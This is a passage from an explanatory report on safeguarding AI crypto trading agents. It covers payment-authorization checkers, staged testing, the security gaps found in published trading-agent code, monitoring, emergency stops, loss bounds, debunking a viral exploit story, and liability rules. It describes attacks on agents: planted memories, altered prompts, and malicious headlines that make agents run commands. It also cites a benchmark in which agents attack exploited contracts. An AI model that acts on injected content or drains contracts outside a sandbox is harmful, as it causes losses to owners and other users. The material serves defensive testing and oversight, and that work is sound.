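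*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Closure, a checker that works out everything a signed message or transaction would let other people do. It compares the possible recipients, total amount and dates with what the owner approved. The team generated 2,130 payment requests, of which 1,680 could lead to a transfer the owner hadn't approved. Simulation accepted 840 of these 1,680, and a policy guard that checks addresses, amounts and tokens accepted 646. Closure accepted none of them, and it accepted all 450 safe requests.

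The team wrote both the checker and most of the attacks, but a separate tool that generated its own sequences of actions found no violation in any request Closure had accepted. The requests were artificial, so the results don't show how often agents encounter unsafe ones. Closure requires the owner to name the payee in advance. This suits an agent buying data, but most swaps need an allowance that Closure would reject.

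*Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,653 USDC payment authorizations used on Base and found that anyone holding the signature could have submitted 98.7% of them. The signature fixes the recipient and the amount, so a thief can't redirect the money. But it usually doesn't identify the order, so someone could claim the payment for a different order at the same price. The paper's MandateLock contract ties each payment to one order and one submitter, and it rejected all 10,800 altered requests in testing. It uses 25% more gas than a transfer that only the recipient can submit.

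## Testing, monitoring and stopping the agent, and tracing a loss

A guard that blocks bad transactions can contain mistakes, and some losses occur that no guard prevents. The owner therefore has to test the whole system before funding it, monitor it afterwards and know how to stop it.

### Four stages of testing

The cheapest test is a replay, in which the agent makes decisions using recorded prices and news. A replay can cover thousands of decisions in a day, which matters because small tests miss rare errors. If an agent makes a disastrous error once in 1,000 decisions, a test of 100 decisions has a 90% chance of missing it. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the owner needs about 3,000 decisions without such an error. Live trading at the pace of the DX Terminal Pro vaults would take a month to produce that many decisions.

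A replay of past events can mislead if the model has already read about them. Wang and Saxena showed three models a false tweet that hackers posted from the Associated Press's account in 2013. Gemini-3.5-Flash sold its shares in only 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies named the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. When the tweet said "the President" instead of "Barack Obama", the model sold in 96% of decisions. It had kept its shares more often with the original because it recognized the tweet, which would not have helped against a new hoax. Testing only on data from after the model's training avoids this problem but leaves much less data.

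Recorded prices also don't react to the agent's trades. In the rebalancing example, the agent lost about $3,850 to its own slippage when it spent 100,000 USDC on ETH. A replay that fills every order at the recorded price would leave out that loss.

The second stage uses a private copy of the blockchain, where the agent can call real contracts without spending real money. The owner can deliberately cause failures, such as freezing a lender halfway through a move, returning an old balance or changing a pool's code after the guard has approved a trade. Researchers use similar set-ups to study attacks. For example, Anthropic's SCONE-bench gives an agent an hour in a sandbox to attack contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025, and the agent succeeds only if its balance grows.

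Nobody else trades on a private copy of the chain, so no bot attacks the agent's orders or brings the pool's price back to the market. Oracles stop updating, and a bridge deposit never arrives because no verifier is watching. The agent should use a test key that controls no real money, because some copies keep the original chain ID, and the real network might accept a leaked transaction signed with the real key.

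In simulated trading, the third stage, the agent makes decisions using live prices, and software records the trades without executing them. This solves the memory problem because the prices postdate the model's training. But simulated orders still don't move the market or face competitors, and a test during a quiet month doesn't show how the agent would behave in a crash.

Wang and Saxena's simulated stock market shows how much the market's reaction can matter. Selling pushes the price down, and value traders buy when it falls below the stock's true value. The 400 agents described earlier, which deepened a crash to 17.3%, followed decisions that DeepSeek-V4-Flash made every 240 seconds. When it made decisions every 60 seconds, the price fell 35.9%. In a replay, the faster agents would probably have looked better, because they could have sold sooner without affecting the price.

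The last stage uses small amounts of real money, which expose the agent to real fees, competitors and bridges but can't show how it will perform with larger amounts. In the example pool, a $500 purchase loses about ten cents to its own slippage, while a $100,000 purchase, 200 times as large, loses over 38,000 times as much. Attackers may also not find a small wallet worth their effort. It is therefore safer to raise the amount in steps and compare actual trading costs with predicted ones at each step.

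Changing the model, the prompts or a tool can invalidate earlier test results, so the owner should repeat the tests after each change. The theft from Grok's wallet came after a rewrite of Bankr's agent dropped an old restriction. Rerunning a saved test for that restriction could have caught the omission.

### What published trading agents leave out

Anyone who builds an agent from a published design has to add the safety limits. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena rated 15 academic trading schemes and audited the code of the seven that had released it. None of the seven has code outside the model that enforces a stop-loss (a sale once the price falls to a set level), a cap on position size, or a limit on the account's total fall in value. None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model.

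Some trading agents have weaker safeguards than their code or papers suggest. In TradingAgents, which has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the stop-loss is only a field that the model fills in when it writes its report. FinAgent includes a stop-loss strategy that its main program never runs. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither. TradingAgents also took more than four minutes per decision in its fastest configuration, so its risk managers, which are part of the model's debate, can't react to a sudden fall.

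The audit also found ways to attack the operator's computer. ContestTrade and FinRobot run model-written code without isolating it from the rest of the machine, so an attacker could use a malicious headline to run commands there. FinMem and FinAgent store memories in a file format that can execute code on loading, so anyone who can tamper with the file can also run code on the machine.

These are academic systems, and none of the seven releases contains code for placing an order, so they can't lose money as published. The danger is that someone will connect one to a wallet or brokerage account and assume it includes the protections described in the paper. For the eight schemes without released code, the ratings depend on papers that may leave out controls the systems have. The code audit relied on three runs of Claude Sonnet 5.5, which agreed on 56 of 63 ratings, and a separate reading of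 the code settled the rest. The review doesn't show what commercial products enforce.

### Signals to watch

The monitor should run on a different machine from the agent and get its data from a different provider. It also needs a record of the data the agent received. In the KelpDAO attack, the compromised servers sent false data to the verifier and correct data to the monitoring tools, so a monitor that read only the chain would have detected nothing wrong beforehand.

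| Signal | Possible cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent trades much more often or buys a new kind of asset | Altered prompt or planted memory | Block new trades |
| The ledger and the chain disagree | Late data, a failed trade logged as a success, or theft | Block new moves and rebuild the ledger |
| The chain shows a transaction that the agent never requested | Stolen key | Move the remaining funds to a new address |
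| Someone adds an allowance, a delegation or a higher limit | Preparation for a theft | Stop the agent and reverse the change |
| A loan's health factor falls towards 1 | Market fall or an error in the lender's price | Repay from a reserve |
| A bridge transfer is late | Paused or robbed bridge | Alert a person and don't resend |
| Several transactions fail in a row | State drift or deliberate interference | Pause and check for a pattern |

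Changes to permissions need the fastest response. Ahmadvand and colleagues have timings for seven bridge hacks in which the attacker first changed an owner, a contract's code or another privileged setting. In four of them, the theft followed within an hour. An owner who is asleep would see the alert too late, so a wallet should wait a day or two before raising a limit or adding a recipient, and let the owner cancel the change during that time.

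Sensitive alarms also stop honest trading. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, an automatic halt froze new orders for ten minutes when a one-minute fall exceeded a set threshold. With the threshold at three standard deviations, a market with 400 DeepSeek agents had 0.6 false halts per calm hour. Raising it to five standard deviations reduced this to 0.2. Combined with hard loss limits, the higher threshold still kept the depth of every crash within 1.5 percentage points of what it was without agents.

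### How to stop an agent that has open positions

The owner can revoke the agent's access, and the wallet provider can refuse to sign its transactions. Shutting down the server stops the agent from making new decisions, but it doesn't stop a thief who has copied the key or cancel transactions the agent has already signed.

A trading venue can also pause trading without the agent owner's consent. In July 2026, an attacker compromised the systems that supplied prices to Ostium, a trading platform on Arbitrum, and used false prices to take $23.75 million from its liquidity vault. Trading was still paused the following week, according to SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026). The attack didn't directly affect traders' positions, but an agent that needed to close one would presumably have had to wait.

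An emergency stop could work in four steps.

1. Block new signatures except those that repay debt, add collateral or cancel an order. The wallet or signing service has to enforce this, because telling the model to stop works only if the model obeys.
2. Cancel what others can still execute. This includes pending transactions, signed offers and old allowances.
3. List what remains open on every chain, such as loans, futures, deposits, transfers in transit and arbitrages with only one side complete.
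4. Close or keep each position according to rules that the owner wrote in advance.

The exceptions in the first step matter because stopping an agent doesn't close its loans. Suppose the agent has deposited 10 ETH, worth $3,000 each, and borrowed 20,000 USDC from a lender that allows debt of up to 80% of the collateral's value. If ETH falls below $2,500, anyone can liquidate the loan. A liquidator who repays all of it receives $21,000 of the ETH, which includes a 5% bonus, so the owner loses $1,000. If the wallet can still repay 5,000 USDC before then, the liquidation price drops to $1,875. A second key that can only repay loans, cancel orders and send funds to the owner's address lets a person make that repayment while the agent stays off.

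Stopping the agent doesn't recall a bridge transfer either. The money may arrive hours later in a wallet that no agent is managing. If the agent had bought ETH on Base to sell on Arbitrum, the owner is left with the ETH and its price risk.

An automatic stop that sells everything can do more harm than one that only halts trading. In Wang and Saxena's market, halting each agent at a 3% loss kept the agents from deepening a fall that had started elsewhere. When the agents instead sold at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales pushed other agents past their own thresholds.

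Waiting works better in the main simulations because the stock's true value never changes and the price recovers. Halting also helped in a simulation where bad news cut the true value by 8%, because agents that kept trading sold near the bottom. But a token can lose nearly all its value and not recover. An owner of xUSD would have done better to sell early, so the halting rule should let the agent sell a token whose backing is in doubt.

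### What limits and a quick stop can save

A spending limit and a quick stop put the same kind of ceiling on a theft as on a faulty agent's transfers. With C₀ for the amount that can leave at once, r for its refill rate, Δ for the time until the stop and V for the total value at risk, Ahmadvand and colleagues give the bound

loss ≤ min{V, C₀ + rΔ}.

Suppose a $500,000 wallet has an allowance of $20,000 that refills steadily at $20,000 a day, and the owner stops the agent six hours after the attack begins. The most a thief can take is $20,000 + $20,000 × 6/24, or $25,000.

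| Time until the stop | Most a thief can take |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $20,139 |
| 6 hours | $25,000 |
| 2.5 days (a weekend) | $70,000 |
| 24 days | $500,000 |

For this wallet, halving the allowance and its refill rate would save $12,500, while cutting the response time from six hours to one would save only about $4,200. But if the owner never checks the wallet, the thief can empty it in 24 days even under a strict limit.

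The $25,000 figure assumes that the allowance refills gradually, that the thief can't raise the limit, and that the limit covers every way value can leave, including old token approvals and purchases of worthless tokens. If the whole allowance resets at midnight, a thief can use it twice and take $40,000. A thief who can raise the limit can take up to the whole $500,000. The limit doesn't cover ordinary market losses or a liquidated loan.

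Ahmadvand and colleagues used a computer model to estimate the losses from past bridge hacks if the bridges had had a rate limit and an emergency stop but were otherwise unchanged. In the model, losses fell from $3.52 billion to $123 million. This estimate assumes that each bridge could pay out $1 million at once, that this allowance refilled at $1 million a day, and that the operators stopped the bridge within an hour.

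Under those settings, a hack can take at most $1.04 million through the limit, so the 65 hacks in the model would have taken no more than about $68 million if the limit had contained them all. At least $55 million of the remaining losses must therefore have come from hacks it didn't contain, partly because the model applies no limit to money that leaves outside a bridge's own contracts. An agent's owner has the same gap if a copy of the raw key exists somewhere.

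The model also leaves out how limits restrict honest users. KelpDAO's bridge held more than $290 million, so with a limit of $1 million a day, its customers would have needed most of a year to withdraw everything. A trading agent also needs room to trade, so its owner might set a tight limit on transfers to other addresses and a separate limit on trading losses.

### Finding the cause of a loss

After a loss, the owner should save the agent's prompts, memory, model version, tool outputs and signing log before restarting anything. The owner can then compare these records with the blockchain.

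| Cause | What the records show | Example from earlier sections |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The agent requested the transaction that the wallet signed | Lobstar Wilde |
| Its keys | The signature is valid, but the agent made no such request | None of the agent cases |
| A contract | The agent's request was sound, but the code did something else or used an old allowance later | The pool that an attacker altered after the check |
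| A price | A trade or liquidation used a price that other markets didn't show | Moonwell's cbETH at $1.12 |
| A bridge | One chain released or created tokens without a matching deposit or burn on the other | KelpDAO |

If the agent requested the transaction, the owner still needs to know why. Wang and Saxena recommend replaying the day with clean data. For example, if the agent buys with the original news feed but doesn't buy when the owner removes one story, that story probably caused the purchase. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the owner needs to run each version many times.

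A loss can have several causes. Ostium's vault lost money because the platform accepted false prices, which the attacker could supply only after breaking into the systems that reported prices. Adding another price check and securing those systems would address different causes of the loss.

### The "$45 million AI agent exploit"

A widely repeated story from 2026 shows why the cause of a loss needs checking. Noda writes in *The $45M AI Agent Exploit That Changed DeFi Security Forever* that attackers fed false prices to AI trading agents and drained more than $45 million from several pools within minutes. The mechanism is plausible, but the article names no affected protocol, transaction or source, although such a theft would have left records on a public blockchain.

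Noda dates the $45 million theft to early 2026 and the headlines to April. On April 3, the same blog, BlockEden.xyz (2026), reviewed the first quarter's DeFi thefts, which totalled about $169 million. The largest it described was $40 million from Step Finance, a portfolio service on Solana. It described no $45 million theft in that quarter, and no primary source appears to confirm one in April either.

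Noda treats Step Finance as a separate case, an "AI-assisted breach" in which agents with excessive permissions transferred more than 261,000 SOL. Step Finance instead called the theft "a result of our executive team's devices being compromised", in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *$40 million worth of crypto stolen from Step Finance* (2026). The theft led the company to shut down a few weeks later, according to Greig's *Crypto platform Step Finance shutting down after $40 million theft*.

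The security firm Halborn concludes that the attackers probably obtained private keys or used malware to trick executives into approving transactions. Hacken, another security firm, describes fake investor calls followed by malware, and links the attackers to North Korea. Neither the company's statement nor Halborn's analysis mentions an AI agent. Halborn puts the loss at about $30 million, while the company puts it at $40 million.

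The meaning of the $45 million figure also changed as the story spread. Wang's *AI Agents Expose Crypto Wallet Security Gap* gives it as the total lost in 2026 through weak AI agent infrastructure, with Step Finance as the main incident, and also mentions the executives' devices. Noda's article lists $40 million for Step Finance and $5 million for a theft at Makina Finance, so the figure may have started as their sum. Halborn also reports an unrelated $45 million that scammers stole from Coinbase users in May 2025 by deceiving people.

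On the available evidence, the Step Finance loss came from compromised devices and probably stolen keys, and the separate AI exploit is unconfirmed. An owner who believed Noda's version might add more price sources, which would not have prevented the Step Finance loss. Halborn instead recommends keeping keys offline, requiring several signatures and securing the devices people use to approve transactions.

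### Who pays for a loss

Under the current terms of the main American providers, the customer usually bears the loss if an agent makes a bad trade. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) reviewed the public disclosures of five platforms and found that all of them put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Robinhood's customers assume all risk for trades by agents they connect, and Robinhood says it doesn't control, supervise or audit those agents. Coinbase's customers take full responsibility for their trading activity. Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did. This comparison may help find the cause, but it doesn't entitle the customer to compensation.

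The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), which protects customers of failed American brokerages, covers up to $500,000 of missing assets, including up to $250,000 in cash. It doesn't cover a fall in an investment's value or a trade that the customer didn't intend. It also doesn't cover ETH in the agent's own wallet, because that ETH isn't in a brokerage account.

American rules on electronic transfers limit how much bank customers can lose to unauthorised payments. This limit generally does not cover payments made by someone the customer has given access to the account, at least until the customer tells the bank to withdraw that access. Whether these rules apply to crypto accounts is disputed, and it is unclear how they would treat a software agent.

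Other financial rules require safeguards but don't make anyone repay an agent's owner. Wang and Saxena cite SEC Rule 15c3-5, which requires US brokers with market access to block orders above preset credit or capital limits. In the EU, RTS 6 requires firms that trade by algorithm to check orders in advance and to have a kill function that can cancel any or all unexecuted orders. These duties fall on brokers and investment firms, not on a private person whose agent trades in a DeFi pool. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions about AI trading agents in June 2026, but this doesn't change who bears an agent's losses.

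Under the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), a company that holds crypto for customers is liable for crypto lost through an incident attributable to it, up to the market value at the time of the loss. This could cover keys stolen from the company's systems, but it wouldn't normally cover a bad trade that the customer's agent had permission to make. Owners who hold their own keys have no custodian to claim from.

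The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so the manufacturer of a defective agent can be liable. But the directive covers injury, damage to property and lost data, not purely financial losses. An owner whose agent buys a worthless token would have to rely on the contract with the provider or on national law.
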